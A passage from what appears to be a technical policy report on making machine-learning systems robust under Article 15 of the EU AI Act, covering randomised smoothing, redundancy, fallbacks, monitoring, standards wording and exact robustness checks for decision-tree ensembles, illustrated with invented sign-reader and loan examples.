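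where L is the largest possible amplification. With a lead of 0.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.42. With L = 1,024 it would be about 0.0004, which is useless. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical testing has the tester estimate a similar slope for a finished network. Here the developer builds the limit in, so the radius is a guarantee.

Networks of this type used to be small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier ones at a radius of 1. Most language models depend on attention layers, which do not fit the scheme without modification, so the method in its current form is of little use for the bank's loan assistant.

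As Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate has the same limitation as any stability test: the stable answer may be wrong.

### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* turns an existing classifier into a new one with a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard version. The program makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel value. It then runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. If nearly all the copies agree despite heavy noise, a small deliberate change cannot swing the vote. The guaranteed radius is

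**R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]**

σ is the standard deviation of the noise. p_A is a cautious, low estimate of how often the classifier gives the winning answer on noisy copies, and p_B is a cautious, high estimate for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. In practice the program sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

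Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier outputs "30" for 97,900 of 100,000 noisy copies. With a 0.1% risk of error, the true share of "30" outputs is at least 97.76%. Φ⁻¹(0.9776) is 2.006, and multiplying by σ gives a radius R of 1.00. If the classifier output "30" for 979 of 1,000 copies, the lower bound would be about 96.1% and the radius 0.88. Even if it output "30" for all 100,000 copies, the radius could not exceed about 1.9, because a sample cannot show that the true share is exactly 100%.

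These are the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct, with certificate | Correct, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail, so accuracy falls. The classifier also has to train on noisy pictures, or it will fail on the copies. In one comparison in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), training with noise raised the share of CIFAR-10 pictures with a correct, certified answer from 10.2% to 69.8%.

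A radius of 1 covers a change of 8 brightness levels in each of about 1,000 pixel values. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, and changing all of them by 8 levels gives a distance of about 12. A sticker of only 20 by 20 pixels that shifts every value it covers by half the range gives a distance of about 17. Both changes are far outside every radius in the table. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure, and these distances support that view.

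The method is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on one graphics processor, which is too slow for a moving car. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 pictures at over 1,500 hours. An answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because it needs only 100 copies of the picture, but in that mode the system declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

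Much recent work tries to reduce this computation. The Laplace-bridged method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times as fast, with higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single run, then subtract a safety margin set on separate pictures. Their certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 points of a full vote, and after about 100,000 pictures the method had saved as much computation as the extra training used.

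The safety margin is guaranteed to hold, with high probability, only for pictures drawn from the same source as those used to set it. A provider that set it in summer would have no such guarantee in November, when the pictures have changed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes less demanding certificates with "marginal" guarantees, which hold on average over pictures rather than for each one. These may be acceptable for a test report on a large sample, but they are less reassuring as a safety check on the particular sign ahead.

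### Cleaning the input or refusing it

A system can also try to remove a disturbance before the network processes the input. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces a picture to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. The method is sensitive to the number of levels. In the paper's example, three levels removed the attack and kept the picture recognisable, but two destroyed the content and 20 failed to remove the attack.

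Input cleaning has a poor record against attackers who know about it. According to Brau and colleagues, cleaning steps and programs that detect suspicious inputs often work against known attacks until stronger or better-tuned ones weaken them. Cleaning may be more useful against natural disturbances such as rain and sensor noise, because these do not adapt to the defence.

Alternatively, the system can detect that an input is unlike its training data and withhold an answer. In such cases, the ISO draft allows the tester to assess the detector instead of the network's answers. The check can be straightforward for a simple table of data. AESIA's guide describes a system that recommends employees for promotion and may have incomplete records for some of them. The system lists employees with less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps before anyone loses a promotion because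 of a missing file.

In this invented example, the sign reader was designed without considering snow, and 50 of 1,000 signs are snowy. It misreads 1% of the ordinary signs and 40% of the snowy ones, about 30 in all. A detector flags 90% of the snowy signs and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones. The system hands these 64 signs to the driver and misreads about 11 of the rest. The estimate of 11 assumes that the snowy signs the detector misses are no harder to read than the other snowy signs, but they may be the ones on which the network is confidently wrong.

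The result also depends on how often it snows. If only one sign in 1,000 is snowy, the same detector raises about 200 false alarms for every nine correct ones, and drivers will soon ignore it. Refusals also need a limit, because a sign reader that skipped half of all signs could easily have a low error rate on the rest. A handover works only if the person has time to respond. A bank employee can spend an hour on an unusual loan application, but a driver passes the sign within seconds.

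### Several channels

AESIA's guide interprets the redundancy mentioned in Article 15 largely as a way to keep the service running. In its police example, the provider installs the system in several data centres, so that a failure at one does not stop officers from using it. This protects against power cuts and broken servers, but not against errors in the model's assessment of a report, because every copy of the model will make the same error.

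Redundancy against wrong answers needs channels that fail in different situations. Suppose three different sign readers each misread 5% of signs, and the car takes the majority reading. If the errors are independent, and treating any two errors as a wrong majority, the chance of a wrong result is

**3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%**

Now suppose some signs defeat all three readers, because fog or a sticker hides the digits from every camera, and the remaining errors are independent:

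| Signs that defeat all three | Each reader alone | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Voting cuts the error rate to about a seventh in the first case and less than half in the third. More readers would not help much. If 11 readers erred independently, the majority would be wrong about six times in a million, but if all 11 misread the same 2% of signs, the error rate cannot fall below 2%. Anyone who claims a benefit from voting should therefore measure how often the channels fail on the same inputs, not just multiply their separate error rates.

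Three networks trained on the same photographs probably share many weaknesses. A camera and a digital map share fewer, because weather doesn't affect the map, though it may be out of date at roadworks. Two channels can't produce a majority, so the carmaker needs a rule for when they disagree. If the car uses the lower of the two speeds, it will rarely drive too fast because of one bad reading, but it will sometimes slow down unnecessarily and annoy the driver behind.

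Channels can also complement each other within a single classifier. MixedNUTS combines a network trained to resist attacks with an ordinary one. Bunzel compared 98 models designed to resist the usual CIFAR-10 attack. MixedNUTS had the smallest gap in accuracy on unaltered pictures, at 4.3 percentage points below the best ordinary network, compared with an average gap of 12 points.

### Fallback modes

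Recital 75, part of the AI Act's introduction, gives one example of a fail-safe plan, a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves its predetermined boundaries. AESIA recommends that the system first alert the people responsible, then shut down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. A loan assistant can stop and leave the application in a queue. But a car that fails to read a sign on a motorway needs a reduced mode in which it can keep driving, because stopping in the middle of the road would be dangerous.

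For the sign reader, this mode could mean using the map alone. Suppose the reader misreads 6% of signs in the rain if it must always answer. If it declines the 10% it is least sure of, it misreads 2% of the remaining 90%, or 1.8% of all signs. The map gives the wrong speed for 3% of the declined signs, which adds 0.3%. The total error rate is then 2.1%, about a third of the original, with no improvement to the network itself.

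But the declined signs are not a random sample. If many are temporary signs at roadworks, the map might be wrong for 30% of the declined signs, and the total error rate would rise to 4.8%. The tester therefore has to measure the fallback's accuracy on the inputs that trigger it. The fallback also depends on the sign reader detecting its own uncertainty, and a sticker on a sign can prevent that.

### Monitoring and retraining

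A system that passed its test can still get worse in use, even if its software doesn't change. AESIA distinguishes changes in the inputs, such as more driving at night, from changes in the right answer for the same input. An example of the second kind for the police software is that a description of a theft that was once typical could become suspicious because of a new kind of insurance fraud.

The most reliable way to notice either is to check a sample of real cases against the truth. Suppose the provider checks 1,000 independent signs a month and investigates if the reader misread 16 or more, the number used earlier as evidence of an error rate above 1%. If the true rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, one month's sample will trigger an investigation about 85% of the time. A provider that doesn't know the right answers can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, as some of the tools in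 AESIA's guide do. That costs less but fails when the model is confidently wrong.

Retraining on recent data is the obvious remedy, though AESIA warns that it is not always feasible. A network that learns new cases may also forget old ones. For example, the sign reader may get worse at reading signs in July after being retrained on snowy winter pictures. Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing stored older examples into the new training data, or by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. They can also release the new version to a small group of users first, which limits the harm if it performs worse.

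The new data can also introduce errors. In AESIA's police example, officers record the correct label when the software makes a mistake, and the provider uses these corrections in later updates. But if officers stop investigating the reports that the software labels false, they will seldom discover that one was true. The provider would then train the next version on uncorrected mistakes. Article 15 is meant to limit this kind of feedback loop. The police could break the loop by investigating a random sample of reports, regardless of how the software labels them.

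### The methods compared

The gains in the table come from different tests and are not directly comparable. Those marked with an asterisk come from the invented examples above.

| Method | Disturbances it addresses | Typical gain | Main cost | Available proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data augmentation | Those imitated in training, such as noise or rain | Clear on those disturbances, often little on natural shifts | Some computing, checks on labels | None |
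| More varied real data | Natural shifts | Up to about 2 points beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, sometimes none | Collecting up to a billion pictures | None |
| Adversarial training | Small worst-case changes of the trained kind | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from about 0% to 75% | About nine times the computing per step, lower ordinary accuracy | None from the training itself |
| Certified training | Small worst-case changes | 66% of CIFAR-10 pictures proved robust at 2/255, 35% at 8/255 | Much lower ordinary accuracy, hundreds of hours of checking | Certain, for each picture the verifier can prove |
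| Limited amplification | Small changes by the Euclidean norm | Up to 8% more certified accuracy than earlier networks of this type | Special layers and training | Certain, for each picture, from one run |
| Randomised smoothing | Small changes by the Euclidean norm | 49% of ImageNet pictures certified at radius 0.5 | Up to 100,000 runs per picture | Holds with high probability, such as 99.9% |
| Input cleaning | Noise, and attacks that do not allow for the cleaning | Varies, and better attacks often undo it | Little computing, lost detail | None |
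| Detection and handover | Inputs outside the domain of use | Misreadings from 30 to 11 per 1,000 signs* | False alarms, a person with time to respond | Statistical test of the detector |
| Several channels | Failures that the channels do not share | Errors from 5% to between 0.7% and 2.3%* | Extra sensors, data or networks | Statistical test, including joint failures |
| Fallback mode | Failures that the system notices | Errors from 6% to between 2.1% and 4.8%* | Reduced service | Statistical test on the cases that trigger it |
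| Monitoring and retraining | Gradual changes after release | Detects a doubled error rate in about 85% of monthly samples* | Checked samples, new tests after each update | Statistical test of each version |

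## Which improvement methods a standard could recommend or require

A carmaker whose sign-recognition system fails in the rain can choose from about a dozen types of remedy, such as adding artificial rain to the training images or falling back on the digital map. A standards committee could help by listing them all in an annex. But readers tend to trust methods that appear in a standard, and a method may stay there for years after researchers have found a better one or found that it does not work.

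### Six things to ask of a method

Before naming a method, a committee could reasonably ask for:

- *A repeatable procedure.* Two competent teams that follow the text should get similar results. "Use adversarial training" is not enough, because it leaves open the attack, its size and the number of steps.
- *A gain that someone else has confirmed*, using tests that differ from the training. The re-tests with AutoAttack showed why inventors' own figures are not enough.
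- *Known side effects*, such as the accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose on ordinary pictures.
- *A stated range of use*, covering the kinds of input, model and disturbance.
- *An affordable cost.* The Commission's request tells CEN and CENELEC to consider the costs of small and medium-sized companies, few of which could generate 300 million artificial training pictures.
- *Acceptance as good practice.*

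In its standardisation request, the European Commission tells the committee to take account of the state of the art, which it defines as a "developed stage of technical capability" based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. The state of the art need not include research that is still experimental or technically immature, so the committee may include a recent method but does not have to. The definition probably also softens the duty in Article 15 of the AI Act to be "as resilient as possible", because Article 8 ties the Act's requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider should therefore not have to rebuild its system every time a paper reports a better result.

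Acceptance by a standards body does not guarantee that a method works. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted word for word as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), credits knowledge distillation with "gradient masking protection against adversarial attacks". In distillation, a developer trains a simpler model on the outputs of a larger one. Masking only stops weak attacks from finding a direction in which to change the input, and RobustBench excludes defences that rely on it alone. Distillation may also make the output change less when the input changes, which would be a real gain, but a committee should want that measured.

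### Four forms of guidance

A committee that is satisfied with a method can write it into a standard in four ways:

| Form | What the provider must do | Possible wording for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Informative catalogue | Nothing | "Methods include training on artificial rain." |
| Duty to consider | Assess the method and record its reasons | "The provider shall consider training on artificial rain and document its decision." |
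| Graded recommendation | Use the method at certain risk levels or justify leaving it out | "Highly recommended at level 2 and above." |
| Mandatory technique | Use the method | "The provider shall train the system on artificial rain." |

A catalogue of methods is the easiest option to agree on, but it cannot support a presumption of conformity. Referring to a list in another standard does not solve this, because under the Commission's request, a clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements that standard addresses.

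The standardisation request describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. It also allows "technology-based" specifications, so a standard might be able to require a particular training method. But that requirement would make no sense for systems that do not learn, which Article 15 also covers.

### What the bias specification does

ISO/IEC have already written this kind of guidance for unwanted bias. Their *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard but can contain requirements. CEN and CENELEC had adopted it by June 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

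The final draft of the specification (ISO/IEC, 2024) combines requirements, recommendations and examples. An organisation must set testable acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system, and must justify them. It must treat the risks it has identified but may choose how. If it finds bias in its training data, it "shall consider" adjusting the data, but it only "should" consider changing the model or correcting the output afterwards. It must also decide in advance when to repeat its tests. The draft lists 26 techniques as examples.

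Much of this would also apply to robustness, and one requirement already addresses it. The organisation must test extreme inputs for each group at risk, to find out whether the model is less robust for some groups than for others.

Two weaknesses would also carry over. The "shall consider" clause does not require a written reason, so an assessor may have nothing to check except a claim that somebody thought about it. The catalogue also gives no figure for the effect of any of its 26 techniques and seldom explains when to use them. According to one entry, raising decision thresholds tends to give more people a positive outcome. This is true if a bank refuses applicants whose risk of default is above the threshold, because raising it from 10% to 15% would let more people through. If the bank instead approves applicants whose creditworthiness score is above the threshold, raising it has the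 opposite effect. The draft does warn elsewhere that measures against bias can fail or make matters worse.

### Technique tables and the ticking of boxes

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four *safety integrity levels*, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with dangerous failures required to be rarer at each higher level. Part 3, on software, has tables grading techniques for each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

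According to *Using a goal based approach to improve the IEC 61508-3 software*, the standard's tables allow a developer to leave out a highly recommended technique, but the developer should explain why and agree this with the assessor. The standard gives no formula for combining techniques, because no single formula would be right for every application.

Ladkin (2010), in *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, reports a consensus among experts that merely following the tables in IEC 61508 has no demonstrable link to software quality. Part of the problem is that the tables' labels differ in scope. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, while "reliability block diagrams" is one specific calculation. A developer could satisfy the entry for formal methods by proving something trivial about its program.

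A vague label can also make a standard seem more restrictive than it is. One line in the tables reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". A blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, says the standard advises against any use of AI above SIL 1, and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in industry. The label seems to cover only the use of AI to correct faults, and a "not recommended" rating is not a ban. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review.

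Lists of techniques also become outdated. The University of Edinburgh lecture *IEC 61508 Techniques* (2024) notes that most design techniques in IEC 61508's catalogue date from the 20th century. Methods for neural networks will probably become outdated faster.

The standard uses tables of recommended methods because testing for the required failure rate is impractical. By Ladkin's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that software fails at most once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of testing without a failure. A 1% error limit for a sign reader is practical to test, since reading 299 independent signs without a mistake is enough to show with the same confidence that the limit is met. Technique tables therefore make sense for robustness mainly where failures have to be too rare to measure, and even there Ladkin knows of no reliable figures that link such rarity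 to the methods alone.

Ladkin's remedy is more useful than the tables. It would require the developer to state which technique it applied, with which tools, and what property the software gained from it. The hardware part of IEC 61508 already has a similar requirement. According to Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a developer that uses a technique from certain tables must apply it thoroughly enough to reach the effectiveness stated there. For software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) now covers using mathematical and logical techniques to establish "exact properties of software".

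### The drafts of 2026

TR 5469 lists five techniques for robust learning: adversarial training, randomised smoothing, data augmentation, regularisation and fault-aware training. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Fault-aware training simulates hardware errors so that the network learns to cope with them. The report calls all five "possibly applicable" and does not require any of them.

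Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, may go further. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers requirements on methods, techniques and architectures, among other things. *Artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The series is about safety functions, so it could help the carmaker but probably not the bank with the loan assistant.

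The European draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, organises its measures by purpose. For adversarial attacks, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling them, and a later clause on acceptance criteria for the tests. If a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify it in its documentation. This flexibility is sensible for a field that changes every year. It also lets a provider argue that adversarial training is too expensive and install an input filter instead, so the outcome depends heavily on how closely the assessor examines the argument.

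The cybersecurity draft covers the paragraph of Article 15 on attacks, so adversarial training and related methods fit better in that draft than in Part 5 of EN 18229, on robustness. Part 5 could then concentrate on rain, faulty sensors, backups and feedback loops.

### Method by method

| Method | Form it could bear | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting methods and their measured effects | Mandatory | Cheap, and possible for any technology |
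| Augmentation for declared disturbances | Graded recommendation | Repeatable and cheap, but needs a test on real disturbances |
| More varied real data | Duty to consider | Uneven gains, sometimes very expensive |
| Adversarial training | Duty to consider, where small deliberate changes are plausible | Well-confirmed gain, but lower ordinary accuracy |
| Certified training, limited amplification | Catalogue | Still largely experimental |
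| Randomised smoothing | Catalogue | Slow, with small guaranteed distances |
| Input cleaning | Catalogue, with a warning about attacks | Poor record against attackers who know about it |
| Detection and handover | Graded recommendation | Works only if a person has time to respond |
| Several channels | Graded recommendation for the highest risks | Gain depends on failures the channels share |
| Fallback | Mandatory plan, free choice of mode | Failures will occur despite training |
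| Monitoring | Mandatory | Performance can decline after any test |
| Retraining | Duty to consider, with new tests | Can undo earlier gains |

Augmentation is a weaker candidate than reporting and monitoring because gains on artificial disturbances often carry over poorly to natural ones. A standard could recommend it more strongly for disturbances that a program can imitate well. Typing errors and electrical noise are easy to reproduce, so a provider that declares them should need a good reason not to train on them. Rain is harder to imitate, so a provider that trains on artificial rain should have to show that it helps in real rain.

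Adversarial training has the best independent evidence of any method in the table, thanks to RobustBench. But it can reduce ordinary accuracy, and where attacks are rare, that loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Requiring it everywhere could therefore make many products worse. A duty to consider it makes sense where someone can tamper with the input unnoticed, for example with medical images that pass through several computer systems.

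There is less evidence on fallbacks and detectors. There seems to be no public ranking of fallback modes, and it is hard to see how there could be one, because the result depends on the inputs that trigger them. Gains from detectors also vary. Anthropic's probes, for example, helped one model far more than another.

A standard can still word these methods more strongly than adversarial training, because a requirement to plan for failure does not rely on a gain measured elsewhere, and the provider can measure the effect on its own product. The provider should also remain free to choose the mode. The sign reader might switch to the map, or a *supervision function* without AI might limit what the reader can output, for example by rejecting any reading above 50 in a town. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 warns that simple limits can be so tight that the whole system just imitates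 the limiter. It also notes that moving systems do not respond instantly. A car that has already reached 80 cannot slow to 30 a moment later, so the supervision function has to act early.

When a system has several channels, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and hardware for them. These differences may help the channels fail separately, but the assessor should still check how often they failed together in tests. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* also covers architectural measures for controlling failures, along with the evidence for a safety argument.

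Monitoring may need only a few lines in Part 5. The Commission's request assigns post-market monitoring to the standard on quality management, so the robustness standard would mainly have to specify what to measure and which result triggers an investigation.

The AI Act puts all high-risk systems in one class, so the committee would have to define its own levels for the graded recommendations. It could base them on the worst harm that a single error could plausibly cause.

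### A sample clause and its check

The following draft makes the provider show a result and leaves the method open:

1. If the system misses its robustness threshold for a declared disturbance, the provider shall apply a method from Annex A or another method that it can justify.
2. The provider shall record the method, its settings, the tools used, the disturbance it addresses and its known side effects.
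3. The provider shall test the system with and without the method on the same inputs. These shall include inputs recorded under the real disturbance, unless the provider shows that it cannot obtain any. The provider shall not use the test inputs for training or for choosing settings.
4. The provider shall report the results for that disturbance, for normal conditions and for every other declared disturbance.
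5. The provider shall claim an improvement only if the method corrects more errors than it introduces and chance is an unlikely explanation, at 95% confidence.
6. If the system still misses a threshold, the provider shall try another method, add a fallback and test the whole system again, or exclude the condition from the domain of use. It may exclude a condition only if the system can detect it and the instructions tell users about it.

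The clause goes from a property to a method to a criterion, much like the TR 5469 scheme that Mariani (2023) describes in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. Mariani's examples of criteria apply to single pixels, images, sequences of images or whole datasets. The provider should state what its criterion applies to, because a limit per image differs from a limit per sign.

Suppose the carmaker has trained its sign reader on artificial rain, and the limit is 1% in each condition. It submits these invented results:

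| Test | Misread before | Misread after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signs in real rain | 30 | 4 |
| 1,000 signs in dry weather | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 signs in low sun | 4 | 17 |

For items 1 and 2, the assessor reads the record and checks that the settings are complete enough for another team to repeat the training. For item 3, the assessor checks that the signs were photographed after the carmaker fixed its settings, since those photographs cannot have influenced the settings. Comparing dates is easier than verifying that the carmaker kept a promise not to look at the photographs.

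For item 5, the assessor needs the result for each sign as well as the totals. In the rain, the new version corrected 28 misreadings and introduced two. If the method had no effect, corrections and new errors would be equally likely, and the chance of 28 or more corrections among the 30 changed results would be less than one in two million. The improvement is real, and four misreadings in 1,000 support an error rate below 1%. The assessor should still check the two new errors, in case the system read a 30 as an 80 both times.

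Item 4 shows that training for rain has made the reader fail in glare. The rise in errors in dry weather could be chance, but 17 misreadings in low sun support an error rate above 1%. The carmaker therefore has to apply the clause again for glare. A table that recommended augmentation would have recorded only that the carmaker used it.

This check needs 3,000 labelled signs and two versions of the network, one of which the carmaker already has. A standard form would help smaller providers. The 61508 Association's *CASS GUIDE 508 SW IEC61508 3 Software TOES v3.3* (2023) supplies templates that developers and assessors can use to demonstrate compliance with IEC 61508-3. A similar template for robustness could have one row for each item of the clause.

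## Decision trees, nearest neighbours and other non-neural learners

The sample clause relies only on test results, so a bank could apply it to a credit-scoring model that contains no neural network. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, note that models built from decision trees are especially common in finance, because they suit data in tables. Tamponi and colleagues point out that decision trees and support vector machines also often work well with little data. For some of these models, a tester can calculate the exact size of the smallest input change that would alter an answer, which is usually infeasible for a large neural network.

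### Linear models: a single division

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the following score is positive, with income and debts in thousands of euros (all values in the bank's examples are invented):

**score = 4 × income − 3 × debts − 60**

An applicant with an income of €30,000 and debts of €15,000 scores 120 − 45 − 60 = 15. If each figure may be off by up to r thousand euros, the worst case is an income that is lower by r and debts that are higher by r. Together they reduce the score by 4r + 3r = 7r. The answer changes when 7r reaches 15, so the distance to the decision boundary is 15/7 = 2.14, or about €2,140. For the maximum-change norm, the general formula is

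**distance = size of the score / sum of the weights, ignoring their signs**

Other norms change only the denominator. For the Euclidean norm, the denominator is √(4² + 3²) = 5, which gives €3,000. For the sum of the changes, it is the largest weight, 4, which gives €3,750, all taken off the income.

A *support vector machine* draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. The same formula applies if the boundary is straight, but many of these machines have curved boundaries, for which there is no such formula. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) compared seven models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. They calculated exact distances for the linear models but had to rely on an attack for the curved support vector machine. The curved machine appeared hardest to fool, although a better attack might have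 found smaller changes that fooled it.

Two linear models had the same 1.5% error rate, but one was much easier to fool. Its training had concentrated the weight on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels could shift the score a lot.

### A single tree: every leaf is a box

A *decision tree* compares one feature at a time with a limit until it reaches a *leaf*, which holds the answer. Suppose the bank's tree first checks whether the applicant earns at least €30,000. If so, it approves the loan when debts are below €20,000; if not, debts must be below €2,000.

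Each leaf covers a box, which is a range of incomes combined with a range of debts. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measure the distance to every box with a different answer. The shortest of these distances is the smallest change that alters the answer. A feature already within the box's range stays the same, and the others move to the nearest edge. The table shows this calculation for two applicants, in whole euros, using the larger of the changes in income and debt as the distance.

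| Leaf | Answer | Applicant 1: income €30,000, debts €15,000 | Applicant 2: income €28,000, debts €21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from €30,000, debts below €20,000 | Approve | Starts here | Income +€2,000, debts −€1,001: distance €2,000 |
| Income from €30,000, debts from €20,000 | Refuse | Debts +€5,000: distance €5,000 | Same answer |
| Income below €30,000, debts below €2,000 | Approve | Same answer | Debts −€19,001: distance €19,001 |
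| Income below €30,000, debts from €2,000 | Refuse | Income −€1: distance €1 | Starts here |

A change of one euro would lose the first applicant the loan, while the second is €2,000 away from getting one. Checking an applicant takes time in proportion to the size of the tree, so a tester can check thousands quickly. Every check also gives a definite answer. If the tree misjudges 10 of 1,000 applicants and another 20 are within the permitted distance of a different answer, the worst-case error rate on that sample is exactly 3%.

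### Expected flips and glitches

The one-euro flip is not necessarily a defect. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits students above a cut-off grade, so two students with almost the same grade can get different decisions. A standard therefore cannot forbid such flips, but it could limit the share of applicants who are close to one, or require a person to review those cases.

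Chandra and colleagues tried to separate expected flips from suspicious ones in a published tree model. An existing tool found a flip close to 258 of 2,200 test points. In 35 cases, nearby training examples also had different labels, so a flip was expected. In 137 cases, the nearby examples all had the same label, and in 86 there were too few to tell.

They suggest looking for *glitches*, where the answer changes and then changes back as one feature rises. For example, a model might reject a student with a grade of 8.60, accept one with 8.65 and reject one with 8.70, a pattern that no cut-off explains. In a breast cancer model, they found a narrow range in which the predicted likelihood of cancer fell sharply and then rose again as the cells became more deformed. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. A ban on large glitches in features such as income would be easier to defend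 than a ban on flips, because a lender should not refuse applicants for earning slightly more.

### Ensembles: exact answers become expensive

Most practical systems add up the outputs of many trees. In a *random forest* each tree trains separately, while in *gradient boosting* each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An input lands in one leaf of every tree, so the number of possible leaf combinations grows very fast with the number of trees.

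Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input that changes a tree ensemble's answer is NP-complete. They did this by converting a logic puzzle into an ensemble in which each tree represents one condition of the puzzle. A tree outputs 1 if the input meets its condition and a large negative number if not, so the total is positive only if the input meets every condition. A fast way to find answer-changing inputs for any ensemble would therefore also be a fast way to solve any puzzle of this kind.

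They also showed how to find the smallest change with a *mixed-integer linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Each question in the trees, such as "is the income below €30,000?", gets a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. Constraints keep the answers consistent. An income below €20,000 must also be below €30,000.
3. Exactly one leaf is active in each tree, and it must match the answers to the questions.
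4. The values of the active leaves must add up to the opposite decision.
5. A standard solver looks for the solution closest to the original input.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver reports that there is no solution, no adversarial example exists for that input.

Chen and colleagues' verification method is much faster but gives only a lower bound on the distance. Suppose an applicant's income is recorded as €30,000, which may be off by €1,000, and an ensemble of two trees approves applicants whose total score is positive. The first tree gives −2 points for incomes below €29,500 and +3 otherwise. The second gives −2 points for incomes of €30,500 or more and +3 otherwise, which is an odd rule, but training can produce such rules. The applicant scores 6 points and is approved.

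The quickest way to bound the score is to add up the worst reachable leaf of each tree. This gives −2 − 2 = −4, which does not rule out a refusal. But the two leaves cannot apply together, because no income is both below €29,500 and above €30,500. If the program merges the two trees and keeps only the pairs of leaves whose boxes overlap, the lowest total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the loan is safe. For a large ensemble, the program merges small groups of trees, then groups of groups, and the bound improves each time. The tester can stop at any point and still have a valid bound.

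The table shows results for boosted trees with ordinary training. The last column gives the average guaranteed distance as a share of the exact distance.

| Data | Exact method, per example | Faster bound, per example | Share of exact distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 99% |
| Web spam | 47 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 66% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 minutes | 5 seconds | about 100% |
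| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 68 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 79% |

At 68 minutes each, 1,000 test cases would take 47 days. The faster bound would take about 22 minutes for all of them. A provider that uses the bound will fail some safe cases, which may be acceptable given the time saved.

The work needed for an exact check depends on the number of features as well as the number of trees. Chen and colleagues show that it grows at most in proportion to (2Kn)ᵈ, where K is the number of trees, n the number of leaves per tree and d the number of features. For 100 trees with eight leaves each and two features, that is 1,600² = 2.56 million, which a computer can handle easily. With 20 features, the bound is too large to be useful.

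### Checking every possible applicant

All these checks start from particular applicants, but newer tools search the whole input space. Chandra and colleagues' program can usually decide within about an hour and a half whether an ensemble has a glitch anywhere, even if the ensemble has 1,000 trees of depth 8.

Other recent tools measure how widespread a problem is. Trees divide the input space into a finite number of boxes, and *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Naik et al., 2025) counts the boxes in which a change to chosen features can alter the output by more than a set amount. In the bank's single tree, one income limit and two debt limits create 2 × 3 = 6 boxes. Crossing the income limit changes the answer only for debts between €2,000 and €20,000, so two of the six boxes are sensitive to income.

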